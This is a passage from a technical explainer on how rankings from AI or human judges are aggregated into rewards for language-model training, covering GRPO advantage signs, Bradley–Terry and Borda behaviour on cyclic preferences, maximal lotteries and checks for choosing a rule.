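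Suppose the example's nine rankings were equally weighted ballots. After step 2, the averages are the win rates, 0.70 for A and B, 0.59 for C and 0 for D. C is above the group's mean of 0.50, so training on these averages would make it more likely. In step 3, A and B share place 1.5, C takes third place and D fourth, so the rewards are 0.88, 0.88, 0.53 and 0.30. C is now below the group's mean of 0.65, so training on the final rewards makes it less likely, although the order is the same.

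Rank spacing works even when judges use different scales, and it prevents extreme scores. However, the program discards how close C came to A and B.

### Nine rankings, opposite updates for C

The full set of standardized advantages for the example, using the outputs of the rules described earlier, is:

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland score | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
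| Bradley–Terry log-score, one fictitious win and loss | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.39 | −1.72 |
| Win rate (Borda count) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.32 | −1.71 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards, weakest majority deleted | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.00 | −1.60 |
| Plackett–Luce strength | 0.73 | 0.91 | −0.02 | −1.62 |
| Rank Centrality strength | 0.93 | 0.72 | −0.03 | −1.62 |
| Bradley–Terry strength | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.06 | −1.61 |
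| Kemeny order, evenly spaced ranks | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Borda order, evenly spaced ranks | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.47 | −1.41 |

In every row, A and B have positive advantages and D has a negative one. C's advantage ranges from +0.58 to −0.47, so the choice of rule and scale alone determines whether the policy becomes more or less likely to write C. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would not fix this, because that division never changes an advantage's sign.

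The sign of C's advantage depends on how far D lowers the mean. With win rates, D's zero lowers the mean to 0.5, so C, at 0.59, has a positive advantage. With evenly spaced ranks, third place out of four is below the mean no matter how bad the fourth response is, so C's advantage is negative. Without D, C would have the fewest wins of the three remaining responses and a standardized advantage of −1.41.

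Win rates reward C and ranks penalize it, but neither is simply wrong. The group is a sample of what the policy writes for this prompt, so if a quarter of its responses are as bad as D, C does win more often than the average response. Once training has made responses like D rare, win rates will penalize C too.

### Noise at full size

Now suppose the four responses are equally good, but the instructions force the judge to rank them. Evenly spaced ranks give standardized advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, exactly as if the differences were real. (Programs that compute the sample standard deviation, with $n-1$ in place of $n$, get 1.16 and 0.39.)

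*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that when the rewards in a group of $n$ are standardized, the squared advantages always add up to the same total ($n-1$ with the sample standard deviation), unless all the rewards are equal. If the gaps between rewards are about as small as the noise, the advantages are still as large as usual, but their signs are random.

Dividing by the spread removes part of the benefit of extra calls to the judge. Averaging nine independent random rankings reduces the typical spread of the four win rates from 0.37 to about 0.12. This shrinks the unwanted update to a third, but division returns it to full size. Ranking the averages again, as the JoyInside system does, also restores the spread, even without division.

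Random advantages average to zero, so they don't push the policy in a consistent direction, but they make each update less reliable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the resulting squared error in a prompt's update. When the program divides by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, this bound is inversely proportional to their variance. If the standard deviation halves and the noise stays the same, the bound quadruples.

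Experiments that dropped the division support this account. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained policies on dense, noisy scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model. Policies trained without the division won more comparisons on two chat benchmarks and wrote more varied responses than those trained with it. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

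*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for open-ended tasks, where training without division improved faster and reached higher rewards. However, that version also multiplied all advantages by 6, so the size of the updates may account for some of the difference.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) keeps the division but rewards each image by its win rate within the group. It trains image generators, whose reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images. Division inflates the small gaps between those scores, which the paper calls an "illusory advantage". Win rates spread the rewards out, but this works only if the judge detects real differences that the scores miss. A judge that flips a coin on every pair in a group of eight still produces win rates with a standard deviation of about 0.19, more than half of the 0.33 that a perfectly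 clear order would give.

Jia and colleagues measured this noise by judging the same responses four times. The variance of a response's reward was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with groupwise ranking. Part of that reduction may be an artifact, because their ranking reward is always zero for responses with wrong answers. The variance also needs to be compared with the differences in reward between responses, since halving every reward would cut the variance by three quarters without making the judge more reliable.

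One result suggests that random rankings can be harmless. Niu and colleagues trained a policy on math problems with rankings that put correct responses above incorrect ones. When they ordered the responses randomly within each group, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 37.5%, compared with 38.0% for their trained ranking model and 36.3% for ordinary GRPO. Most of the gain over GRPO therefore didn't depend on the ranking model's judgment.

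This may be because their method raises any negative advantage of a correct response to at least −0.001. If all eight responses are correct and their order is random, the ones ranked high by chance get a full positive advantage and the others are barely penalized, so the policy becomes more likely to write correct responses. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from such a group. Open-ended writing has no correctness label on which to base this safeguard, so the result doesn't show that random orders are harmless there.

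### One very bad response

The standard deviation causes a different problem when one reward is extreme. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, calculated the limit. As one reward in a group of $n$ falls toward minus infinity, the standardized advantages approach

$$-\sqrt{n-1} \quad \text{for that response}, \qquad +\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} \quad \text{for each of the others}$$

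When one of four responses scores far below the others, its standardized score approaches −1.73 and the other three approach +0.58. This limits the outlier's effect on the update, but it also shrinks the differences among the other three toward zero. The policy therefore learns to avoid the worst response but learns almost nothing about which of the others is best.

The example comes close to this limit with the weakest of the Bradley–Terry priors discussed earlier, where D's advantage is −1.73 and A's is only 0.13 higher than C's. Without the division, the gap between A and C would be the full 0.45, but D's advantage would be −5.9.

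A more robust average is not enough to solve this. *MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, mainly to limit the effect of rare high rewards in small groups. In the example, the median number of wins is 17.5 and the median distance from it is 1.5, so a plain version of the method would give A and B advantages of +1, C −1 and D −11.7. This restores the contrast between A and C, but it also makes C's advantage negative and gives D a negative advantage almost twelve times as large as C's.

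Li, Tian and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable if the program only shifts and rescales the rewards. Either the outlier's advantage grows without limit, or the differences among the others shrink to zero. Their own method therefore bends the scale. If $u$ is a reward's distance from a robust center, the program replaces it with

$$\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}$$

before rescaling. Small distances stay almost the same, and none can exceed $\kappa$.

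Win rates and ranks are bounded, which is why Niu and colleagues prefer ranks to reward-model scores. But bounded values can still be compressed. D's advantage is −1.71 on win rates, almost at the limit of −1.73, because the other three win rates are so close together. Evenly spaced ranks keep D at −1.34 and leave more room between the others, but they also add gaps where the judge may have seen no difference.

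### When a reward depends on the rest of the group

Every reward in the table depends on which other responses the policy wrote, so C would score differently in a group without D. An absolute score doesn't depend on the other responses, and the usual justification for subtracting the group's mean assumes that rewards don't either.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what GRPO does in this case, without division by the standard deviation. For a response $y$ in a group of $n$, let $\text{own}(y)$ be its expected reward and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total expected reward of the other $n-1$ responses, given that $y$ is in the group. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes $y$. Up to a constant factor, the expected update is

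$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the change in parameters that makes $y$ more probable. To raise the group's average reward, the update needs $\alpha = 1$, so that each response gets credit for its effect on the others. GRPO has $\alpha = -1/(n-1)$. The reason is the group's mean, which includes the other responses' rewards. If $y$ raises those rewards, it raises the bar that it has to clear.

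With absolute scores, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every $y$ and drops out, but it can seriously harm training when the rewards are for diversity. Gao and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the range of opinions in surveys, using two responses per question. GRPO raised the model's squared error from 0.20 to 0.49 because the model collapsed onto the majority answer. An update with $\alpha = 1$ lowered the error to 0.08.

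Win rates are a special case because each comparison awards exactly one point in total, which fixes the group's mean at 1/2. Any gain for $y$ is a loss for the others, and $\text{ext}(y)$ equals a constant minus $\text{own}(y)$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{own}(y) + \text{constant} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,\text{own}(y) + \text{constant}$$

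GRPO therefore makes a response more likely if it tends to beat the policy's current responses. Gao and colleagues call the extra factor of $n/(n-1)$ harmless when win rates are the only reward. If a developer adds a reward for correctness, the factor changes the weight of win rates relative to correctness by a third for groups of four and by a seventh for groups of eight.

The fixed total also keeps the average reward at 1/2 however much the responses improve. Copeland scores, ranks with shared places and strengths that sum to 1 have fixed totals too. A developer who uses any of these rewards therefore needs a separate measure of quality to track progress during training.

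### Why the update has no objective

Ordinary training increases some objective, such as the expected reward. When the rewards are win rates, the group's average reward can't be that objective because it never changes. Gao and colleagues proved that, in general, no objective has this update as its gradient.

To see why, let $a(y, y')$ be the probability that $y$ beats $y'$, minus 1/2. The expected advantage of $y$ is the average of $a(y, y')$ over responses $y'$ sampled from the policy. If the expected advantages were the gradient of an objective, the objective's mixed second derivatives would be equal, so making $y'$ more common would change the advantage of $y$ by as much as making $y$ more common changes the advantage of $y'$. But the first effect is $a(y, y')$ and the second is $a(y', y) = -a(y, y')$.

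The update does have an objective when every $a(y, y')$ is exactly the difference between two scores. It is then the gradient of the policy's average score, since raising one probability always lowers others and the conflicting effects cancel. These score differences form the score part of the Hodge decomposition of win margins described earlier, so only the cyclic part prevents the update from having an objective. Margins can have a cyclic part even when the majorities form a consistent order, as the earlier 70% example showed, so the lack of an objective doesn't imply that training will go in circles.

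### A clear winner and a cycle

Gao and colleagues also proved that, for a policy that chooses from a fixed set of answers, the update stops only when every answer the policy still gives has the same value of $\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y)$. For win rates, this means the same expected win rate. They confirmed such stopping points by training a model to choose among four options with a diversity bonus. In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the final probabilities differed from the prediction by at most 0.018 in total. What follows applies the theory to a judge's preferences, which those experiments did not test.

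Suppose one response beats every other by majority. Its expected win rate is above 1/2 while the policy still produces other responses, so each expected update raises its logit, the number from which the policy computes its probability. Its probability can still fall for a while if a weaker but more common response gains faster by beating the rest. Eventually the policy produces only the winning response, and the updates stop because that response can only tie with copies of itself. A 51% majority leads to the same result as a 90% majority, but more slowly. The penalty for drifting from the reference model usually stops this process before the other responses disappear.

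The example's cycle behaves differently. D soon disappears because it never wins. Among the other three, the expected win rates depend on what the policy mostly writes:

| Policy | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 51% | 39% | **52%** |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 47% | **71%** | 48% |
| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | **63%** | 51% | 28% |

When A is common, C has the highest win rate. As C spreads, B does best against it, and as B spreads, A does best against B. The updates would stop at the group's maximal lottery, a mix of 5/9 A, 1/9 B and 3/9 C where all three win half the time, but training isn't guaranteed to reach it.

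Gao and colleagues compare the updates to replicator dynamics, the equations biologists use for competing populations. In the standard version, the shares in a cycle like this one circle the balanced mix forever, and updates of finite size can push them farther from it. The comparison is only approximate for a policy that adjusts logits. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the dynamics, and in one of Gao and colleagues' diversity tests it lowered the final share of the best answer from 0.88 to 0.69.

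In practice, a policy is unlikely to go visibly through a full cycle. It rarely writes the same text twice, so it would have to cycle between types of response, such as accurate, clear and brief ones. Judges' preferences contain few cycles, the reference penalty can damp the policy's movement, and many runs use each prompt only a few times. The more realistic risk is that training stops partway through a cycle, leaving the policy favoring whichever type was ahead at the time.

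A developer can rule out circulation by comparing every response with a fixed reference response instead of the rest of the group. The reward no longer depends on the policy, so an ordinary objective exists. But the winner depends on the reference. In the example, C has the highest win rate when the reference is A, A when it is B, and B when it is C.

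## Training a reusable reward model on cyclic preferences

Every method so far computes a group's rewards from the judge's rankings of that same group, so the judge has to run throughout training. A developer can instead collect rankings once, for many prompts, and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a single response and returns a score. The reward model then scores new responses without further comparisons.

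The data for a reward model are much sparser than a win matrix. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, which had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, or more than 26,000 for each chatbot. A reward model's training set usually compares each response only once, which is too little to estimate a separate score for it. The network has to predict scores from features of the text, so training on one response also changes the scores of similar responses.

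### Why no score can represent a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is evenly split, a reward can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. No reward can agree with a cycle, because numbers cannot form one. Without a cycle, the majorities form a complete order from best to worst, and any scores that decrease along that order agree with all of them.

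The log-odds measure how badly scores fail on a cycle. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are $s_i - s_j$, so around any loop they sum to zero. In the example, A beats B at odds of 6 to 3, B beats C at 7 to 2, and C beats A at 5 to 4, which gives

$$\ln\tfrac{6}{3} + \ln\tfrac{7}{2} + \ln\tfrac{5}{4} = 2.17$$

If these are the judge's true win rates, neither more data nor a larger network will remove the discrepancy.

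Training with the usual Bradley–Terry loss produces a compromise between conflicting preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimizing this loss minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the real and predicted win rates. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. The model therefore learns the closest win rates that scores can produce, and which win rates are closest depends on which pairs the developer collected. That is why comparing one pair more often changed the winner in the earlier fits.

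Pukdee and colleagues also identify a kind of data that Bradley–Terry scores always fit. If the developer draws every winner from one source and every loser independently from another, such as a strong and a weak language model, the win rates contain no cycles. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to write it than the second. But no judge has compared the responses, and the reward measures resemblance to the strong model.

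### Learned scores follow the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that training with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, which it defines as the average probability of beating another response. This extends the total-wins property of a Bradley–Terry fit to a whole population of judgments. The theorem requires unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can give each response any score, and a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite.

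They are concerned with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input. This may be the identity of a human judge or the instructions given to an AI judge. Suppose the example's rankings came from separate instructions to reward accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the developer pooled them without recording which instruction produced each ranking. The Bradley–Terry loss would then combine the three standards by Borda count, although nobody chose that rule.

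Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show what this can do with five people who rank three colors:

| Number of people | Order |
|---|---|
| 2 | Red, green, blue |
| 3 | Blue, red, green |

Blue is the first choice of a majority and beats each of the other colors 3–2. But red has 7 wins in total, blue has 6 and green has 2, so a reward model that meets the theorem's conditions scores red highest. It would have scored blue highest if nobody had been asked about green. The fitted model predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of the people prefer red to blue.

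Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. The policy trained with a reward model answered "red" almost every time, but it answered "blue" when they left green out of the data. In a third test, three equally common preference orders formed a cycle, and the policy answered "green" with probability one. The preferences didn't favor green, but chance differences in the learned rewards broke the tie, and training amplified those differences.

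Whether red is the wrong answer depends on what the rankings represent. Nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. If the five rankings are noisy measurements of one true order and the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, red is the better estimate. If the five people want different things, there is a strong case for blue, because a majority prefers it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Borda as a rule that favors responses most people find acceptable over responses that a narrower majority prefers, and reports the classic complaint that it rewards bland responses.

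Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that omit the Pell Grant, a US aid program for poorer students, while the low-income minority badly needs that information. If 80% of users gain 1 point from the omission and 20% lose 10, the omission lowers the average by 1.2 points, yet the answer that omits the grant wins 80% of comparisons. A model trained by least squares on absolute ratings would learn the average rating instead, which is an argument for pointwise scores when a minority has much more at stake.

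Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested this on a data set that mixes two instructions, to prefer helpful answers and to prefer harmless ones. The spread of the predicted scores showed where the two instructions conflicted. Penalizing responses with a wide spread also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers from a chatbot that a user had tricked into breaking its safety rules.

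### Training on one label per pair

Reward models can overrule majorities, yet they work well in practice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this is because most data sets contain only one verdict per pair. Each observed win rate is then 0 or 1, so a response's total wins equal the number of opponents it beats (its Copeland score), and the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in the same order as that score. If one response beats all the others in the data, it gets the highest reward. When several people have judged each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their verdicts with the majority verdict before training, which has the same effect.

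The guarantee for single labels is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns the labels that happen to be in the data. Suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen person about each pair of colors. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the others with probability 0.6:

| Result of the three labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| Red beats both others | 40% |
| Blue beats both others | 36% |
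| The labels form a cycle | 24% |

Red, the Borda winner, comes first more often than blue, the majority's choice. A network also reintroduces win rates, because it treats similar comparisons from different prompts as repeats of one comparison. If it is trained on many pairs that resemble red against blue, it learns that blue wins 60% of them rather than that blue always wins.

Majority labels restore blue, but they require several verdicts on each pair, and in the running example they produce the Copeland tie between A, B and C. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce their data to majority labels, on the view that minority verdicts are noise.

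### Shared features can override a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that the model can score each response freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests two requirements on reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its fixed features, with learned weights. Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if every ranking places one response above another, the reward does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs fit one order, and some choice of weights can produce that order, the rewards follow it. The paper proves that training with the Bradley–Terry loss can violate both requirements, as can training with a wide class of similar losses.

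A small case shows how. Suppose eight out of ten rankings read W, X, Z, Y and the other two read Z, Y, X, W. All ten place Z above Y. Each order is one that a weighted sum of the two features below can produce. The Bradley–Terry loss sets the weights to about 0.73 and 0.34, which gives these rewards:

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 1.80 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1.07 |
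| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Y gets a higher reward than Z, although every ranking puts Z above Y and 80% of the rankings share the same complete order. The features of Y and Z are almost identical, so the second weight would have to exceed the first by 100 to give Z a one-point lead. That would ruin the predictions for the other pairs, and fitting those pairs reduces the loss more. If each response had its own free score, Z would have come out ahead because it won 14 comparisons and Y won 4.

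Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority fails unanimity in some cases. They designed a rule that meets both requirements. It applies Copeland scores only to orders that some choice of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. A developer can use a linear program, a standard optimization method, to check whether an order is possible. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), Hollender and Kraiczy later found that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can also enforce both requirements.

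These theorems prove that failures exist but don't show that they are common. In the case above, the reversed gap is 0.004, much smaller than ordinary training error. Most developers train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case, but they note that the failure extends to richer models.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats it as self-evident that a final ranking should respect both unanimous and majority preferences. The unanimity requirement is hard to dispute, but the majority requirement is not neutral when the data are noisy, because it can rule out the response that is best under a statistical model of the noise. In the earlier set of 11 rankings, A was the Condorcet winner, but B was the best response under the Bradley–Terry model.

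Dong and colleagues divide the part of the loss that a perfect predictor would avoid into two terms. The embedding loss comes from responses that the features cannot tell apart, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that the features do distinguish but that no score can represent. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but raise a lower bound on the agreement cost, because they reveal more cycles.

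Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. If the features distinguish all three, the best scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. The avoidable loss is 0.057 per comparison, all of it agreement cost. If the features cannot distinguish the first response from the third, the predictions and the avoidable loss are the same, but the loss is all embedding loss.

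As this case suggests, richer features do not by themselves make a reward model worse. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, adding features never raises the total loss, because the model can ignore those it does not need. In experiments with three real data sets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at a medium number of features. Cycles alone cannot explain this, so limited data or imperfect training must account for much of it. In either case, testing on held-out comparisons is a practical way to choose the size of the representation.

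### When cycles become almost certain

Liu, Long and colleagues argue that reward models face a deeper problem because cycles are nearly unavoidable. They assume that at least three labelers each rank $n$ responses, independently and without ties. If every order is equally likely, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The result also holds if the rankings follow what they call the Luce model, which gives rankings the same probabilities as the Plackett–Luce model described earlier. The strengths must stay within fixed limits, so that no response becomes infinitely better or worse than the rest.

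In this theorem, the number of annotators stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues cite it as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but under the Luce model, adding annotators usually makes cycles less likely. The stronger of two responses wins more than half the time, so if the responses in a fixed set differ in strength, the majority preferences come to match the order of strength as rankings accumulate, and the cycles disappear.

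If repeated calls to one judge are independent and follow the Luce model, the judge's long-run win rates fit Bradley–Terry scores exactly. Any cycle among nine rankings is then a sampling error, and a reward model that pools evidence from many prompts is a good way to remove it. The theorem shows that a small sample of rankings from a large group will contain cycles, but it doesn't show that the underlying preferences are cyclic.

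The other assumptions also fit poorly. Calls to one judge share errors, and a judge that returned the same ranking every time would produce no cycles, however many responses it ranked. Response groups are also small. A group of four contains four triplets, so even if nine independent rankings were completely random, the 7.8% cycle rate per triplet given earlier means that at most 31% of these groups would contain a cycle. The judges in the earlier tests produced far fewer cycles.

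The theorem is more relevant when a few standards replace the labelers. If a developer gives accuracy, clarity and brevity one vote each, the number of voters is fixed at three, and repeated calls would only make each standard's order more certain. Genuine cycles are then likely if there are enough responses. But the three orders would not be independent, since an accurate response is often clear too, and that agreement makes cycles rarer. Liu, Long and colleagues also give a rough figure that doesn't depend on the number of voters. About 6% of all the ways to divide a population among the six possible orders of three responses produce a cycle.

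### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A model that compares two responses directly can represent any set of preferences, including cycles. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, trains a network to predict the probability that one response beats another given the prompt. It then treats training as a game between two policies, each of which tries to write responses that beat the other's. The target is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time:

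$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

Maura-Rivero et al. and Halpern et al. explain that, for a single prompt with a fixed set of responses and no penalty for drifting from a reference model, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the responses that no other response or mix of responses beats on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1. Liu, Long et al. proved that, when no pair is tied, the equilibrium consists of one response only if there is a Condorcet winner.

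For the running example, the maximal lottery is the mix mentioned earlier, with probabilities of 5/9 for A, 1/9 for B, 3/9 for C and 0 for D. To check this, take the win margins (A over B by 3, B over C by 5, C over A by 1, and each of them over D by 9) and compute the lottery's average margin against a rival that always writes the same response:

| Rival's response | Calculation | Average margin |
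|---|---|---|
| A | (5 × 0 − 1 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 9 | 0 |
| B | (5 × 3 + 1 × 0 − 3 × 5) / 9 | 0 |
| C | (−5 × 1 + 1 × 5 + 3 × 0) / 9 | 0 |
| D | (5 × 9 + 1 × 9 + 3 × 9) / 9 | 9 |

No single response beats the lottery, so no mix of them does either.

A and B tie on Borda count, but A is five times as likely as B in the lottery. Borda count weights all opponents equally, while the lottery's probabilities must balance so that no response beats the lottery on average. C beats A by 1 and loses to B by 5, so one part of B offsets C's advantage over five parts of A. In any three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the fewest wins of the three, but it gets a higher probability than B because A's margin over B is larger than C's margin over A.

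Maximal lotteries handle exact copies of a response better than Borda counts do. When the policy writes an exact copy of C, the two versions share C's 3/9 and A and B keep their probabilities, whereas under Borda an equivalent copy put B ahead of A. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the lottery, however similar they are. For reward models, they describe a partial remedy that gives a response less weight in the Bradley–Terry loss when many others resemble it, though this depends on how the developer measures resemblance.

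A maximal lottery also limits how badly the policy can serve people with different preferences. Suppose each person values every response between 0 and 1, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter $\eta$ that sets how reliably they pick the response they value more. The policy can then be measured by the ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value it achieves. Halpern and colleagues report that for large $\eta$, the worst-case ratio is about $\eta/2$ for a maximal lottery, which is the lowest any rule can guarantee, and at least about $\eta$ for the Borda winner. These worst cases matter for an AI judge only if its rankings stand for people or standards with real differences in value.

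In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained against its own outputs behaved as the theory predicts. It answered "blue" almost every time in the five-person example, whether or not green was an option, and it gave each color about a third of the time when the preferences formed a cycle. The experiments tested only three one-word answers to one prompt, so they confirm that the mechanism works but not that it is useful for long responses.

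### The cost of mixing responses

In a cycle, every response the policy can write loses to another one by majority. If the cycle reflects tastes, such as preferences among three styles of joke, a mix of styles may suit users better than any single style. But with medical advice, a user who gets one answer does not benefit from other users getting a different one.

The mix is also sensitive to small changes in the data. As noted at the start, a change to one of the nine rankings would have been enough to make A the Condorcet winner, and A's probability would then have jumped from 5/9 to 1. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model softens such jumps. With a penalty of strength $\tau$, the equilibrium satisfies

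$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \text{ beats } \pi^*)}{\tau}\right)$$

If the reference model writes all four responses equally often and $\tau$ is 0.1, this gives A about 50%, B 28%, C 22% and D 0.2%. B is now more likely than C, so even the order of the probabilities depends on the strength of the penalty.

If the cycle is only noise, mixing makes the policy less likely to write the best response. Under the Mallows model fitted earlier to A, B and C, with a dispersion of 0.65 and all orders equally likely beforehand, A is the best response with a probability of 55%, B with 34% and C with 11%. A policy that always writes A is therefore right 55% of the time, while one that samples from the maximal lottery is right only 38% of the time, mainly because the lottery gives C a third of the probability. The loss in quality may still be small, since noise mostly produces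 cycles among nearly equal responses.

Liu, Long and colleagues see frequent mixing as a benefit because it preserves minority preferences. They proved that under the Luce model, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls toward zero as the number of responses $n$ grows. With nine rankings, it falls roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.8}$. But if the nine rankings come from repeated calls to one judge and the responses differ in strength, the same model implies that one response is the best in the judge's view. Mixing then preserves sampling errors, because there is no minority to protect.

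Training is also harder with a pairwise model. For 16 responses, a scalar reward model needs 16 evaluations, while a pairwise model needs up to 120, or 240 if each pair is evaluated in both orders. The policy also needs opponents, usually its own current or earlier versions, and simple updates can circle the equilibrium instead of reaching it. The reference penalty makes the equilibrium unique but does not guarantee that a given algorithm will find it. Unlike a scalar reward model, a pairwise model can also mistakenly predict cycles that were absent from its training data.

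For a developer who knows which standards conflict, a simpler option is to train several reward models, each representing one consistent set of preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe methods for doing this. Training one reward model for each of the three orders in the example, and weighting each model by how often its order occurred, would preserve the cycle. The developer could then sample among the models, choose the one that suits a particular user, or decide openly how much each standard should count toward a single reward.

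## Choosing an aggregation rule and checking the choice

No aggregation rule suits every set of rankings, but a developer can eliminate poor candidates before paying for full training runs. These steps go from cheap to expensive:

1. State the aim. Decide whether the rankings are repeated measurements of one true order or reflect standards that conflict.
2. Inspect the noise. Repeat some comparisons with the responses shuffled, and check whether cycles fade as the repeats accumulate.
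3. Shortlist two or three rules that fit the aim and the data.
4. Compare them on held-out rankings, which the rules did not use.
5. Compare them with trusted labels, such as expert judgments.
6. Train a small policy with each remaining rule, using several random seeds.

| Condition | Rule to try first | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Few repeats per pair | Win rates, or Bradley–Terry scores with a fixed prior | Chance leads look like real ones after division by the standard deviation |
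| Uneven schedule | Bradley–Terry or Rank Centrality | Neither makes up for missing comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit follows the most-compared pairs if the model is wrong |
| Many ties | Half a win each, or Davidson's model with one tie parameter for many prompts | Differences that the judge missed count as equality |
| Cycles that fade with repeats | Kemeny | One wrong ranking can change the winner |
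| Persistent cycles | A separate score for each standard, with explicit weights | A bias or factual error in every call looks like a conflict of standards |
| Unequal judges | Bradley–Terry with reliability weights estimated over many prompts | The fit can give almost no weight to the only judge without a common bias |

Each candidate on the shortlist is a rule together with its settings, such as the prior, the treatment of ties and the reward scale. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), for example, lists the Kemeny rule twice, once ignoring ties and once counting them as half a win.

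### When the choice matters little

The developer should first compute the advantages under each shortlisted rule for a few hundred response groups. If the advantages are nearly the same across rules and rarely differ in sign, the choice of rule hardly matters.

Under strong stochastic transitivity, if response A beats response B, A also does at least as well as B against every other response, so A has at least as many total wins. If the judge has also compared every pair equally often, Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and Bradley–Terry agree at least on the order of the responses, apart from ties.

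For example, in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank the answers of five versions of a Llama model to 3,000 questions, five times per question with the answers shuffled. Two rankings of the same answers ordered about 11% of pairs differently. Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, Bradley–Terry and Mallows still produced the same order of the five versions, even though one version beat the next in only 52% of comparisons. Fifteen thousand rankings can reveal a lead that small, but with nine independent rankings, a response that wins 52% of the time would lose the majority vote about 45% of the time, and different rules could easily pick different winners.

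### Aggregation by Consistency

When the rules do disagree, a developer can test how well each one reproduces its own result. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, call their version of this test Aggregation by Consistency. It assigns each ranking at random to one of two halves, applies every candidate rule to both halves and measures how far apart the two outputs are. After many random splits, it keeps the rule with the smallest average distance:

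$$\arg\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(f(R_1),\,f(R_2)\big)\right]$$

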